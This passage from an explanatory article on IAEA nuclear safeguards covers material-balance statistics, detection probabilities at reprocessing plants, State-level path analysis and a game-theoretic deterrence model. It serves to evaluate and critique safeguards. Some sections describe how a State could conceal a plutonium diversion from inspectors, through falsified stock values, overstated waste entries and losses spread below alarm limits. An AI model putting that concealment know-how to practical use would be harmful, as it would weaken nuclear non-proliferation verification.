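where δR and δS are the relative standard deviations of the two errors. The formula allows no such cancellation between receipts and shipments, because it takes errors at different measurement points to be uncorrelated. To obtain σMUF, the operator adds the variances of receipts, shipments and the change in stock, and takes the square root.

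Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, stress that inspectors must estimate the random and systematic parts of the measurement error separately, because the two add up differently. The standard international guide to measurement uncertainty does not try to separate them. Calculation mistakes can also distort σMUF. The 1982 manual mentions containers that arrive during the period and are still there at the end. The same measured value is added to the balance once and subtracted once, so its error cancels completely, and an operator who overlooks this will report too large a σMUF.

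### What the test can detect

MUF combines many separate measurements, so it follows a normal distribution fairly closely. In a one-sided test with a false alarm probability (α) of 5%, inspectors raise an alarm if MUF exceeds 1.645 × σMUF. If an amount M is missing, the detection probability is

P(detection) = Φ(M/σMUF − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. For a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity (SQ), the results are:

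| σMUF | Detection of 8 kg, α = 5% | Detection of 8 kg, α = 1% | Loss detected with 95% probability, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 kg | 95% | 84% | 7.9 kg |
| 8 kg | 26% | 9% | 26 kg |
| 80 kg | 6% | 1% | 263 kg |

With a σMUF of 80 kg, the test raises an alarm 6% of the time when 8 kg is missing and 5% of the time when nothing is missing. The result therefore gives inspectors almost no evidence about whether 8 kg is missing.

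The IAEA's published figures for the expected relative uncertainty of a material balance are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. At 1%, a σMUF of 2.4 kg corresponds to 240 kg of plutonium per balance period. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1% plutonium, so 240 kg is the amount in about 24 tonnes of fuel. An annual balance therefore gives 95% detection of one SQ only at a plant that reprocesses no more than about 24 tonnes a year, while commercial plants can reprocess hundreds of tonnes.

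### The dispute over large reprocessing plants

Critics of the IAEA have based their case on this arithmetic. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, consider a plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year with an uncertainty of 1%. They estimate that a loss would have to reach 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 SQs, for accountancy to detect it with 95% probability at a 5% false alarm rate. This agrees with the table, since 246 kg is 3.29 times a σMUF of about 75 kg. They report that the IAEA acknowledged it could not reach 90–95% detection of one SQ at such plants and adopted a looser "accountancy verification goal" based on what measurements could achieve. In their view, the Agency lowered its standard to one that its existing safeguards could meet.

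Cochran reaches a similar conclusion from reprocessing plants' inventory differences, which he puts at 0.5–1% of throughput. This is 4–8 kg of plutonium at a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, and some commercial plants are ten times larger. He argues that a State could divert one SQ without detection in about a month at a large plant and in a year at a pilot plant. If his range is read as σMUF, an annual test under the normal model would detect the loss of 8 kg at the large plant with a probability of only 6–7%, which supports his claim. At the pilot plant the probability would be 26–64%, so his claim there is too strong.

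The IAEA answers that it adds containment and surveillance and other measures to the annual balance. Kuperman and colleagues list seals on tanks of plutonium solution, cameras that follow spent fuel from the storage pool to the point where machines chop and dissolve it, short-notice inspections, and a search for hidden plants across the State. They reply that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. They also doubt that the IAEA could find every hidden plant.

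The critics are right that annual accountancy at 1% uncertainty cannot protect a large plant against the loss of one SQ. But 6% is a lower limit on the whole system's chance of detecting the loss, because adding a measure cannot reduce the chance that at least one measure detects it. How much higher the system's chance is depends largely on the cameras and seals, whose contribution the IAEA could not quantify in 1983.

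Kuperman and colleagues also point out that the expected uncertainty for reprocessing was 1% in both 1990 and 2001. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the same figure. The unchanged figure is weak evidence that measurement has not improved, because the IAEA set these values in the 1970s, as levels that plants could achieve in normal operation. The IAEA regularly updates a separate list of target values for individual measurement methods.

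A large MUF can come from plutonium powder that has stuck to equipment and built up over the years, and sometimes operators can find this powder only by dismantling and cleaning the plant. If inspectors report a possible diversion before then, they may well be wrong, but if they wait, they may miss the deadline for timely detection.

### Diversion into MUF and diversion into D

A State that removes 8 kg can treat its books in two ways. It can record the closing stock as 8 kg lower, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. The records are then true, the loss appears in MUF, and the State relies on inspectors to attribute it to measurement error. Alternatively, the State can leave the recorded stock unchanged, which is called diversion into D. The books then balance, but some containers hold less than recorded, and inspectors can discover this only by measuring them.

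To calculate the D statistic, inspectors measure a sample of items in each stratum, average the differences between the operator's values and their own, and multiply by the number of items. They combine the strata with the signs of the balance equation, plus for opening stock and receipts, minus for shipments and closing stock. Subtracting D from MUF replaces the operator's values with the inspectors' values, so MUF − D is the inspectors' own estimate of how much is missing. The expected results for a loss of 8 kg are:

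| How the State hides the loss | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All into MUF | 8 kg | 0 | 8 kg |
| Half into each | 4 kg | −4 kg | 8 kg |
| All into D | 0 | −8 kg | 8 kg |

D is negative because the State has overstated the closing stock, which enters the balance with a minus sign. If the State puts the whole loss into D, a test on MUF raises an alarm no more often than it would by chance. The same is true of a test on D if the State puts the whole loss into MUF, so inspectors need both tests.

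A State can also shift a loss from MUF to D by overstating its waste. If it declares 8 kg more plutonium in waste drums than they contain, the MUF falls by 8 kg. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners". They are attractive because waste is hard to measure, with an expected uncertainty of 25% for a waste store.

### Why the two tests are correlated

The operator's measurement errors enter both MUF and D. Let O be the total error that the operator's measurements contribute to the balance, and I the total error from the inspectors' measurements. If nothing is missing, then

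MUF = O, D = O − I, MUF − D = I

Suppose the inspectors measure every item with their own instruments, which are as accurate as the operator's, so that O and I are independent and have the same variance σ². MUF then has variance σ², D has variance 2σ², and their covariance is σ², because O is the only part they have in common. The correlation is

σ² / (σ × √2σ) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

If inspectors measure only a sample from each stratum, D becomes more uncertain but its covariance with MUF stays the same. The correlation between D and MUF is then σMUF/σD, which falls to 0.4 if σD is 2.5 times σMUF.

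This correlation helps the inspectors. If the operator's scales read slightly high at the closing stocktaking, the error makes MUF smaller, which helps to hide a loss from the MUF test, but it also makes D more negative, which brings the test on D closer to an alarm. The two tests therefore miss together less often than they would if they were independent, so multiplying their miss probabilities overstates the chance that both miss.

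A joint test uses the covariance directly. It treats MUF and D as a pair with a two-dimensional normal distribution and calculates the chance that both stay within their alarm limits. The IAEA's 1982 manual includes a function for such calculations. Take a σMUF of 2.4 kg, and inspectors who measure everything as accurately as the operator, so that σD is 3.4 kg. To keep the overall false alarm probability at about 5%, they allow 2.5% for each test. The chances of detecting a loss of 8 kg are:

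| How the State hides the loss | MUF and D tests, misses multiplied | MUF and D tests, with covariance | Single test on MUF − D, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All into MUF | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| Half into each | 52% | 59% | 95% |
| All into D | 66% | 68% | 95% |

The test on MUF − D does best here because the State cannot weaken it by dividing the loss. Setting its alarm limit correctly requires the covariance of MUF and D. The variance of MUF − D is σMUF² + σD² − 2 × covariance, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4 kg in this example. Inspectors who treated MUF and D as independent would omit the covariance and calculate 4.2 kg. They would then set the alarm limit at 6.8 kg instead of 3.9 kg, and detect the 8 kg loss with a probability of 69% instead of 95%.

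In practice, inspectors measure only a sample, often with portable instruments that are less accurate than those in the operator's laboratory. If σD is 6 kg, the standard deviation of MUF − D rises to √(6² − 2.4²) = 5.5 kg, and the probability of detection falls to 42%. The test on MUF alone has a 95% chance of detecting the loss if the State diverts all the material into MUF. The IAEA therefore evaluates all three statistics.

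These results require the inspectors' errors to be independent of the operator's. If both sides use the operator's scales or the same faulty reference material, the shared error cancels in D, and the two sets of values agree while both are wrong. If inspectors measure nothing in a stratum, the IAEA uses the operator's value for it when calculating MUF − D. The result can't reveal falsification in that stratum, even though it is called an inspector's estimate.

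### Successive balances

One period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock. If the operator measures it as 3 kg too high at the end of January, January's MUF is 3 kg too low and February's is 3 kg too high. The errors in adjacent balances therefore tend to have opposite signs.

Burr and Hamada, in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, set out the algebra. Let σI² be the variance of the error in each stock measurement and σT² the variance for net transfers (receipts minus shipments). If all errors are random, each balance has variance 2σI² + σT², and adjacent balances have covariance −σI². Their correlation is

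−σI² / (2σI² + σT²)

With equal variances this is −1/3. If the transfer errors are small enough to ignore, it is −1/2.

Consecutive monthly balances share a stock measurement, because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. When twelve balances are added, the errors in the eleven intermediate stocks therefore cancel. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 kg for each stock measurement and 1 kg for each month's net transfers. Only the errors in the first opening stock, the last closing stock and the twelve transfers remain, so the year's total has a variance of 14 kg² and a standard deviation of 3.7 kg. Treating the balances as independent, each with a variance of 3 kg², would give a variance of 36 kg² and a standard deviation of 6 kg.

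Systematic errors in the transfers have the opposite effect, because they push every balance in the same direction. In this example, adding a shared systematic error of 1 kg a month to the transfers raises the covariance of every pair of months by 1. Adjacent months then have a covariance of −1 + 1 = 0, so checking only adjacent balances would show no correlation. Yet the standard deviation for the year rises to 12.6 kg, more than three times its value without the systematic error.

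### Turning the series into independent residuals

In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps current measurements or estimates of all the material in the plant, with their uncertainties, and makes them available to the IAEA with little delay. Inspectors can then calculate balances far more often than once a year. Burr and Hamada describe a reprocessing plant with a balance about every ten days, usually without stopping to clean out the equipment.

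Tests for a series are simpler if its members are independent, so analysts transform the balances first. They predict each balance from all the earlier ones, subtract the prediction from the actual balance, and keep only this residual. Suppose monthly balances have a variance of 3 kg² and successive balances have a correlation of −1/3. If the January MUF is 3 kg, the predicted February MUF is −1 kg. If the actual February MUF is 1 kg, the residual is 2 kg. The residual has a variance of 3 − 1/3 = 2.67 kg², or a standard deviation of 1.63 kg, so its standardised value is 2/1.63 = 1.2. The March prediction uses both the January and February balances.

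Sandia National Laboratories credits Pike and Woods with developing this transformation, which produces a series called SITMUF (standardised independent transformed MUF). Picard later found a short way to calculate it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the balances, analysts find the lower triangular matrix C for which CCᵀ = Σ and multiply the series of balances by the inverse of C. If no material is missing, the transformed values are independent, each with mean zero and standard deviation one. Alarm limits therefore depend only on the length of the series, and analysts do not have to simulate each plant to find them.

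Analysts often apply Page's test to the transformed series. The test adds each new value, minus a small allowance, to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it becomes negative. A run of slightly high values can raise an alarm even if none of them would stand out alone. According to Sandia, papers from the late 1980s onwards found that the test works well for many patterns of loss when inspectors do not know the pattern in advance.

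The transformed values are independent only if Σ is correct. With a poor estimate of Σ, some correlation remains and the actual false alarm rate differs from the intended one. A poor estimate is most likely at a new plant, which has little measurement history. Burr and Hamada propose using the plant's first balances to improve the estimate, assuming that nothing is missing in that period. A diversion already under way would therefore make the errors look larger than they are.

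An alarm may also have an innocent cause. Beedgen reports in *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* that a program for testing such series, used on data from real plants, was also useful for monitoring the process and the instruments. The transformation also does not protect against false data. A State that falsifies the contents of its tanks diverts into D, and inspectors still need their own measurements to detect it.

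### What frequent testing gains and costs

An abrupt diversion takes the whole amount in one balance period, while a protracted diversion spreads it over many. According to Pillay (1989), in *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, testing each balance by itself suits a single large loss, but a series of small losses calls for tests that combine several periods.

In the monthly example, an annual test at α = 5% detects a loss of 8 kg with 69% probability, however the State spreads the loss over the year. If inspectors tested every month at 5%, they would have at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. To keep the yearly rate at 5%, they would have to reduce each test's false alarm probability to about 0.4%, which raises the monthly alarm limit from 2.8 kg to 4.6 kg. A State that spreads the 8 kg evenly takes two-thirds of a kilogram each month, which is well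 below this limit.

| Test, with a total false alarm probability of about 5% a year | 8 kg in one month | 8 kg spread evenly over the year |
|---|---|---|
| One annual test | 69% | 69% |
| Twelve monthly tests | 98% | 14% |
| Both, with 2.5% for each kind | at least 96% | at least 57% |

Monthly tests also detect the abrupt loss much sooner. An annual test might not detect it for eleven months, whereas the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium is detection within one month. Using both kinds of test lowers the probability of detecting an abrupt loss only slightly compared with monthly tests alone, and it keeps most of the annual test's probability of detecting a protracted loss.

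*On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, by Avenhaus and Jaech, gives the general result. As Sandia summarises it, if inspectors do not know the pattern of a protracted loss and fix the total false alarm probability, the best test is a single balance over the whole period. Weighting the intermediate balances can improve on it only if the pattern is known. Similarly, dividing a plant into smaller areas helps to locate a loss but doesn't make a loss spread over several areas easier to detect. Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors, but Burr and Hamada later found that systematic errors do not change the conclusion.

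For the large reprocessing plants in dispute, frequent balances therefore help detect abrupt losses but do little to detect slow ones. Kuperman and colleagues cite a 1990 analysis by Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that weekly balances could detect the abrupt loss of one SQ. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year handles about 150 kg a week, so an uncertainty of 1% is roughly 1.5 kg, well below the 8 kg in one SQ. But a full stocktaking takes about a week, so the operator has to measure or estimate the material while it is still in the process, which adds error. If the State takes the 8 kg over a whole year, the uncertainty of the annual balance applies again, up to 80 kg, and the chance of detection is again about 6%.

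## Models of the paths a State could take to bomb material

A State that takes separated plutonium from a reprocessing plant already has the material for a bomb, but one that takes natural uranium still has to enrich it, or irradiate it in a reactor and extract the plutonium. Inspectors may notice any of these steps. Accountancy covers only declared material, so to estimate the overall chance of detection, planners have to list the possible routes, estimate the chance of detecting each step and decide how to combine those chances. The IAEA lists the routes in its official planning, and a group of researchers based in Germany has published a method for combining the chances.

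### The State-Level Concept

Since 2004 the IAEA has used the term State-Level Concept for planning safeguards for a State as a whole. According to Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), planners originally treated each facility separately, and around 2000 they developed "integrated safeguards". These combine inspections at declared sites with the wider access to information and places that a State grants under an extra agreement called an additional protocol.

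The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains the change. From the late 1980s, inspectors followed the Safeguards Criteria, which specified how often and how thoroughly to check each type of facility. The Criteria were based on an analysis of how a State might divert material and what inspectors would need to detect, but they listed only the activities. Inspectors therefore concentrated more on completing the activities than on what they were supposed to detect. Under the newer concept, planners write a State-level approach, which sets objectives for one State and lists measures that could meet them. They then schedule the work in an annual plan.

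Planners adapt the approach to the State using six State-specific factors, which the IAEA describes as an exhaustive list:

- the type of safeguards agreement, and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about the State;
- the State's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities;
- the technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that keeps the nuclear accounts, for example whether it carries out its own inspections;
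- the IAEA's ability to use certain measures there, such as unannounced inspections or remote monitoring;
- cooperation between the State and the IAEA, for example whether reports arrive on time and inspectors receive visas;
- the IAEA's experience in the State, including unresolved anomalies and practical problems such as power cuts.

For each State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a team of IAEA staff called a State evaluation group carries out an acquisition path analysis. The team lists the technically plausible paths to material for a bomb, but not the steps for making the weapon itself. Bytchkov and Cooley report in *IAEA Safeguards System*, written for a Russian–American expert dialogue, that the IAEA counts a path as plausible if the State could use it to acquire one significant quantity (SQ) of weapons-usable material within five years.

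In 2014 the IAEA gave the example of a State with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor, both declared. One path has four steps, and planners set a technical objective for each:

| Step | Place | Technical objective |
|---|---|---|
| Take uranium | Declared conversion plant | Detect the diversion |
| Make the uranium into targets | Undeclared workshop | Detect undeclared target manufacture |
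| Irradiate the targets to make plutonium | Declared research reactor | Detect misuse of the reactor |
| Extract the plutonium | Undeclared plant | Detect undeclared reprocessing |

Planners prioritize steps according to what the State can technically do, how close the material is to being usable in a bomb, how many paths include the step, and how effectively the IAEA can address it. The last criterion avoids wasted effort, but a State trying to escape detection would prefer the steps that inspectors find hardest to detect.

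### Performance targets

A technical objective names a step that inspectors should detect, and planners need a performance target to specify how reliably inspectors should detect it. Renis, Radecki and Morizot (2016), who all worked at the IAEA, define performance targets in *Developing a State-Level Safeguards Approach* as the verification goals that inspectors should meet in their activities. The IAEA took several more years to put such targets into general use. The IAEA (2018) listed the ability to derive the frequency and intensity of inspections from performance targets among its highest-priority needs, and by its own later account it started a project to define the targets in 2019.

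The project ended in 2023, and the IAEA completed its new internal procedure in 2024. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the procedure. Planners first estimate how long the State would need to complete each path. They class a path as near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if between two and five, and long term if five or more. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing one SQ, so that different teams would estimate these times in the same way.

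Planners then set a coverage goal for each path, with higher goals for short paths that involve sensitive steps, such as diverting separated plutonium or misusing an enrichment plant. They set performance targets for the individual steps so that together they meet the coverage goal, and finally choose the inspections and other activities. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied this procedure to 45 States, all of which had an additional protocol and a "broader conclusion", the IAEA's finding that all of a State's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

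### Which numbers are public

The IAEA has published detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% for declared facilities. The choice among them depends on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection. In 2014 the IAEA intended to keep expressing its objectives at declared facilities as probabilities of detection within a given time. For undeclared material and activities, it planned to specify the level of effort only "in more general terms".

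The IAEA has published much less about the newer targets. Its 2023 report under the same title mentioned "departmental values" for performance targets without giving them. Its fuller 2025 account gives no numbers for the coverage goals or the targets, and no rule for combining the targets on a path's steps into coverage of the path. None of these accounts gives an overall probability of detecting a violation in a State. The IAEA states its yearly result in words. For a State with the broader conclusion, for example, it reports that it found no indication of diversion or of undeclared activities, and concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

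Some of the performance targets may not be probabilities. For steps at undeclared sites, the IAEA relies on analysis of information at headquarters and on visits under the additional protocol. It reassesses a State's ability to develop enrichment, reactors and reprocessing "with a frequency specified by the performance targets". It is easy to check how often analysts do this work, but the frequency does not establish how likely they are to find a hidden plant.

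Lockwood, Gazze and Goodman defend this difference in *The Role of Performance Targets in Safeguards*. Two of them worked for the US government and the third was on leave from the IAEA. They want targets that link inspections to the probability of timely detection, but they accept that detection of undeclared activities "cannot be quantified in the same way". For these activities, they suggest measuring due diligence: whether analysts look for indicators, follow them up and keep their knowledge of the State's capabilities current.

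Without the combining rule, outsiders can't determine whether the IAEA treats the steps on a path as independent. Its procedure gives some reason to doubt that the steps are independent. To save effort, the IAEA may use one inspection to meet several technical objectives. If an operator deceives the inspectors on that visit or keeps them out of a building, several objectives may fail together. A single State evaluation group also assesses all the information about a State, so a wrong assumption by the group could affect its assessment of every undeclared step.

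### Objections about judgement

In 2012 some member States objected to the State-Level Concept and to how the IAEA's staff, the Secretariat, had explained it. The Secretariat produced reports in 2013 and 2014 and held extensive consultations, but the concept was still debated, according to *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021) from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna.

Bytchkov and Cooley set out the main concerns. The result of a path analysis depends on how each group judges what a State can do and how long it would need to develop what it lacks. Critics have questioned whether factors such as cooperation are objective, and how planners turn them into more or fewer inspections. State-level approaches are internal documents, so nobody outside the Secretariat, including the State concerned, can assess them. Bytchkov and Cooley also feared that objectives tailored narrowly to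 each State might be less objective and transparent.

The IAEA had answered several of these points in 2014:

- Path analysis makes no judgement about a State's intentions.
- The six factors rest on facts and exclude political considerations, and the IAEA had used such factors under other names since 1978.
- Each State evaluation group follows set procedures, and its reports go through several levels of review.
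- The Secretariat consults the State and discusses relevant parts of the approach with it.
- The concept gives the IAEA no new rights and changes no existing obligation.

These answers deal better with political bias than with inconsistent judgement. Whether a State's reports arrive on time is a fact, but someone still has to decide how many inspections late reports should add. Two careful teams with no political motive could disagree about whether a State needs three years or six to build a reprocessing plant, and so about how much effort to devote to that path.

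The newer procedure addresses this problem more directly. Bytchkov and Cooley had recommended standard methods for estimating capabilities and path times, and a technical procedure for setting performance targets. The IAEA now has both and describes the results as consistent and reproducible. It has not published the data that would let others check this, such as how closely two teams agree when they analyse the same State separately.

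It is also unclear how much the targets reflect what detection requires and how much they reflect the IAEA's resources. The Secretariat's instructions take account of which measures are available and how efficient they are, and the system has to stay within existing resources. For almost all States covered so far, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell. This could mean that the old inspections were poorly distributed, or that planners set the targets at a level the existing inspections could meet. Critics have made the second complaint about the safeguards goals for large reprocessing plants.

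### A graph of materials and processes

In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues propose a formal, quantitative version of path analysis. They argue that the IAEA has to divide its budget between declared facilities and the search for undeclared ones, and that it can't justify the division if it measures its effectiveness in only one of these areas. They also want to replace what they call "reasoning-with-words" with a procedure that others can reproduce.

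The model starts from a graph in which each node is a form of nuclear material, such as natural uranium or spent fuel, and each edge is a process that turns one form into another. Each edge is one of four types: diversion from a declared facility, misuse of a declared facility, processing in a clandestine facility, or undeclared import. Two nodes can have several edges between them, because a State might enrich uranium in either a declared plant or a clandestine one. If the State has no declared enrichment plant, the analysts delete the edges for misusing one, but they always keep the edges for clandestine enrichment.

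Experts then score each edge for technical difficulty, time and cost, from 0 (very attractive to the State) to 3 (very unattractive). The edge's weight is the average of the three scores. For example, an edge with scores of 2 for difficulty, 1 for time and 3 for cost has a weight of 2. The experts leave out the risk of detection by inspectors because the model adds it later.

A computer program next finds every path from the starting node to weapons-usable material. It uses depth-first search, which follows one route to its end, then backs up to the last junction and tries the next branch. A path's length is the sum of its weights, so shorter paths are more attractive to the State. Listner and colleagues keep the long paths too, because a State might accept a slower or more expensive route if inspectors watch it less closely.

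On the inspectors' side, analysts estimate the cost of each technical objective and the non-detection probability β that it leaves on each edge it covers. The IAEA's possible strategies are the combinations of objectives it could pursue. For a given path and combination, the model multiplies all the miss rates:

β(path) = β₁ × β₂ × β₃ × …

The product runs over the steps on the path and the objectives that address them. The model counts a path as undetected only if inspectors miss every step on it.

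Listner and colleagues assign each miss rate to one step and one objective, regardless of whether inspectors have missed the other steps. Multiplying these rates, as they do, therefore assumes that misses are independent, both between steps and between objectives on the same step. They justify the multiplication only as "the product rule for probabilities" and do not mention the assumption at this point.

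### A path with three steps

In one IAEA example, a State secretly makes plutonium in a research reactor. Suppose it already has the uranium. Inspectors have a 0.8 probability of missing the workshop that makes the reactor targets, 0.8 of missing the reprocessing plant and 0.7 of missing the misuse of the reactor. The probability that they miss all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.45, so they would detect the path 55% of the time, although they would detect no single step more than 30% of the time.

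If misses at different steps coincide as often as their miss rates allow, the path's miss rate is that of the best-watched step, 0.7, and the detection probability is only 30%. If the misses coincide as rarely as possible, the path's miss rate is 0.3. This could happen if hiding one step exposed another, for example if the State moved work out of the reactor building into a workshop that satellites can see.

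An intermediate case may be more realistic. The workshop and the reprocessing plant are both undeclared, and the IAEA looks for both mainly by analysing information at headquarters. A State could put them on the same closed military site, where the same secrecy would hide both. If the IAEA either detects both of these steps or misses both, and the reactor step is independent of them, the path's miss rate is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

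To decide whether these chances deter the State, the model assigns payoffs. A State that completes a path undetected gains d, and a State that inspectors catch loses b. Its expected payoff from trying is

dβ − b(1 − β)

If it complies and there are no false alarms, its payoff is zero. It is therefore deterred if dβ is less than b(1 − β), which means that β must be below b/(d + b). With d = b = 1, the limit is 0.5:

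| How the misses are related | Path's miss rate | State's expected payoff | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap as little as possible | 0.30 | −0.40 | Yes |
| Independent | 0.45 | −0.10 | Yes |
| The two undeclared steps fail together | 0.56 | +0.12 | No |
| All three steps fail together | 0.70 | +0.40 | No |

The outcome in this example therefore depends on the assumption that the steps are independent, and even a modest correlation would reverse it. If detection fails at all three steps together in 21% of cases and independently in the rest, the miss rate reaches 0.5 and the State no longer expects to lose by trying.

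If ten weak measures each detect a path 10% of the time, the product rule gives a combined miss rate of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, which is low enough to deter the State in this example. If all ten depend on the same satellite images and the same analysts, the miss rate could be as high as 0.9. The model also uses the same false alarm probability for every combination of objectives the IAEA could choose, so extra measures seem to improve detection without adding false alarms. In practice false alarms accumulate, as they do with monthly tests of the material balance.

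Analysts could include dependence without changing the rest of the model, since it enters only through β. One cautious approach is to group the steps that share a source of information, take the lowest miss rate in each group, and multiply those rates together. This gives 0.56 for the path above. The result is an upper limit on the miss rate if the groups are independent of each other. Analysts can debate whether the groups are independent more easily than they can debate an exact correlation.

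### Payoffs and deterrence

Whether the State is deterred depends on the payoffs as well as the miss rates. If it would lose three times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, the limit on β rises to 0.75 and the State is deterred even if the steps are fully dependent. If it would lose half as much as it would gain, the limit falls to one third and the State goes ahead even if the steps are independent. Listner and colleagues let the user choose any values that preserve the State's order of preference: undetected acquisition, compliance without an alarm, a false alarm, and, last, being caught.

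Listner and colleagues set the value of success on a path at the length of the shortest path divided by the length of that path, so the shortest path is worth 1 and a path twice as long is worth 0.5. With b = 1, the limit on β for the path worth 0.5 is 0.67, so inspectors can accept a higher miss rate on longer paths. This supports the IAEA's practice of setting higher coverage goals for shorter paths, although the difference in the model comes from what the State stands to gain, while the IAEA bases it on a provision in the safeguards agreements.

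False alarms make deterrence harder. If a false alarm occurs with probability α and reduces the State's payoff by f, the expected payoff from complying is −fα instead of zero, and deterrence requires β to be below (b − fα)/(d + b). With a 5% false alarm probability and f = 0.5, the limit in the example drops only from 0.50 to 0.49. The drop would be larger if false alarms were more common or more damaging.

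All of this assumes the State knows the miss rates. A State that believes its concealment defeats every measure at once will act on a miss rate of 0.7 even if the true rate is 0.45. It might also know better than the inspectors which steps share a weakness, because it designed the concealment.

### Equilibrium and the effectiveness score

If the IAEA can't afford to cover every path, its best choice depends on what the State will do, and vice versa. The model treats this as a game and solves for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy.

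Suppose two paths are equally attractive, with d = 1, and the State loses 3 if caught. Covering a path cuts its miss rate from 1 to 0.2, but the IAEA has the resources to cover only one. If it always covers the first path, the State takes the second and gains 1. If it picks either path with equal probability, and the State has to act without knowing the choice, the miss rate on each path averages 0.6. The State's expected payoff from either path is then 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so it complies. This is an equilibrium because the State would lose by switching to either path, and the IAEA gains nothing by changing its plan while the State complies. Listner and colleagues count such randomisation of technical objectives as an advantage of their approach.

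The IAEA's own payoffs run from 0 for compliance without an alarm, through −e for a false alarm and −a for a violation it detects, down to −c for a violation it misses. After setting c at 1, the model defines effectiveness as

E = 100% + the IAEA's expected payoff in equilibrium

E is 100% if the State complies and there are no false alarms, and 0% if it violates the agreement with no chance of detection. The model can also repeat the calculation under different budget limits to find the cheapest set of objectives that achieves a given score.

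This score differs from the probability of detection. In the three-step example with independent misses, inspectors would detect the path 55% of the time, but E is 100% because the State never tries it. If the misses occur together, the State does try it. With a = 0.5, the IAEA's expected payoff is then −0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.85, and E is 15%. A planner who wrongly assumed independent misses would report an E of 100% instead of 15%.

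The score also changes sharply near the limit. In this example, raising the miss rate from 0.49 to 0.51 cuts effectiveness from 100% to about 25%. Nobody can estimate the chance of finding a secret reprocessing plant that precisely, so a single score could be very misleading. Analysts should vary the miss rates, the payoffs and the degree of dependence, and report the range of scores. Listner and colleagues recognise that the parameters affect the outcome in complex ways, and planned case studies to test how sensitive the results are to them.

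### Estimating the chance of finding an undeclared facility

The game requires a miss rate for every step, including steps at sites inspectors don't know about. Listner and colleagues regard this requirement as the main criticism of their method. A secret plant could be anywhere in a State, evidence of an undeclared import could be anywhere in the world, and it isn't clear in advance which indicators would reveal them. Listner and colleagues offer four ways to estimate the miss rate as a starting point for discussion.

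The **analogy approach** estimates the probability of detecting undeclared facilities from the detection probability at declared ones. If inspectors using every available measure miss 10% of violations at declared facilities, analysts assume that they would also miss 10% of undeclared facilities. If inspectors use only half the measures, the assumed detection probability falls from 90% to 45%. Listner and colleagues consider this approach simple but almost impossible to validate. It is probably also too optimistic, because inspectors have no list of secret plants to sample from.

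In the **Bayesian approach**, analysts calculate the probability of a secret activity, given the indicators they have found, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. They then simulate many combinations of indicators to find how often this procedure misses a real activity. The IAEA's Physical Model, a technical description of the fuel cycle, lists indicators for each process and how strongly they point to it. The difficulty is the prior probability, which is how likely the activity was before anyone looked at the indicators.

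Suppose an indicator appears 60% of the time if a secret plant exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't, and analysts raise an alarm when they put the probability of a plant above 50%. If their prior probability is 10%, seeing the indicator raises it to 57%, so they raise an alarm, and the miss rate is 40%. If their prior is 1%, the indicator raises it to only 11%, so they never raise an alarm, and the miss rate is 100%. To avoid discriminating between States, analysts would have to use the same prior for all of them, which Listner and colleagues admit hardly reflects reality.

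Dependence between indicators also matters here. If analysts with the 1% prior see two such indicators and treat them as independent, the probability rises to 59% and they raise an alarm. But if the second indicator is a news story that repeats the first, it adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 11%.

The **frequentist approach** estimates the probability that inspectors miss a violation by dividing the number of past violations they missed by the total number, missed and detected. This requires only counting, but Listner and colleagues point out that there are few cases of non-compliance to count. The estimate is also likely to be too low, because analysts can count a missed violation only after someone has discovered it by other means. For example, analysts who knew of six detected violations and two missed ones would estimate 25%, but the true figure would be 50% if another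 four missed violations had never come to light.

The **process approach** divides the analysis of information into the five stages of the intelligence cycle: planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Analysts estimate a miss rate for each stage. A violation gets through if any stage fails, for example if collectors find the right photograph but nobody passes it on. The total miss rate is therefore

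β(total) = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃)(1 − β₄)(1 − β₅)

Listner and colleagues assume here that the errors are independent. They like the approach because it shows where to improve the process, but it requires estimating an error rate for every stage, which is not easy.

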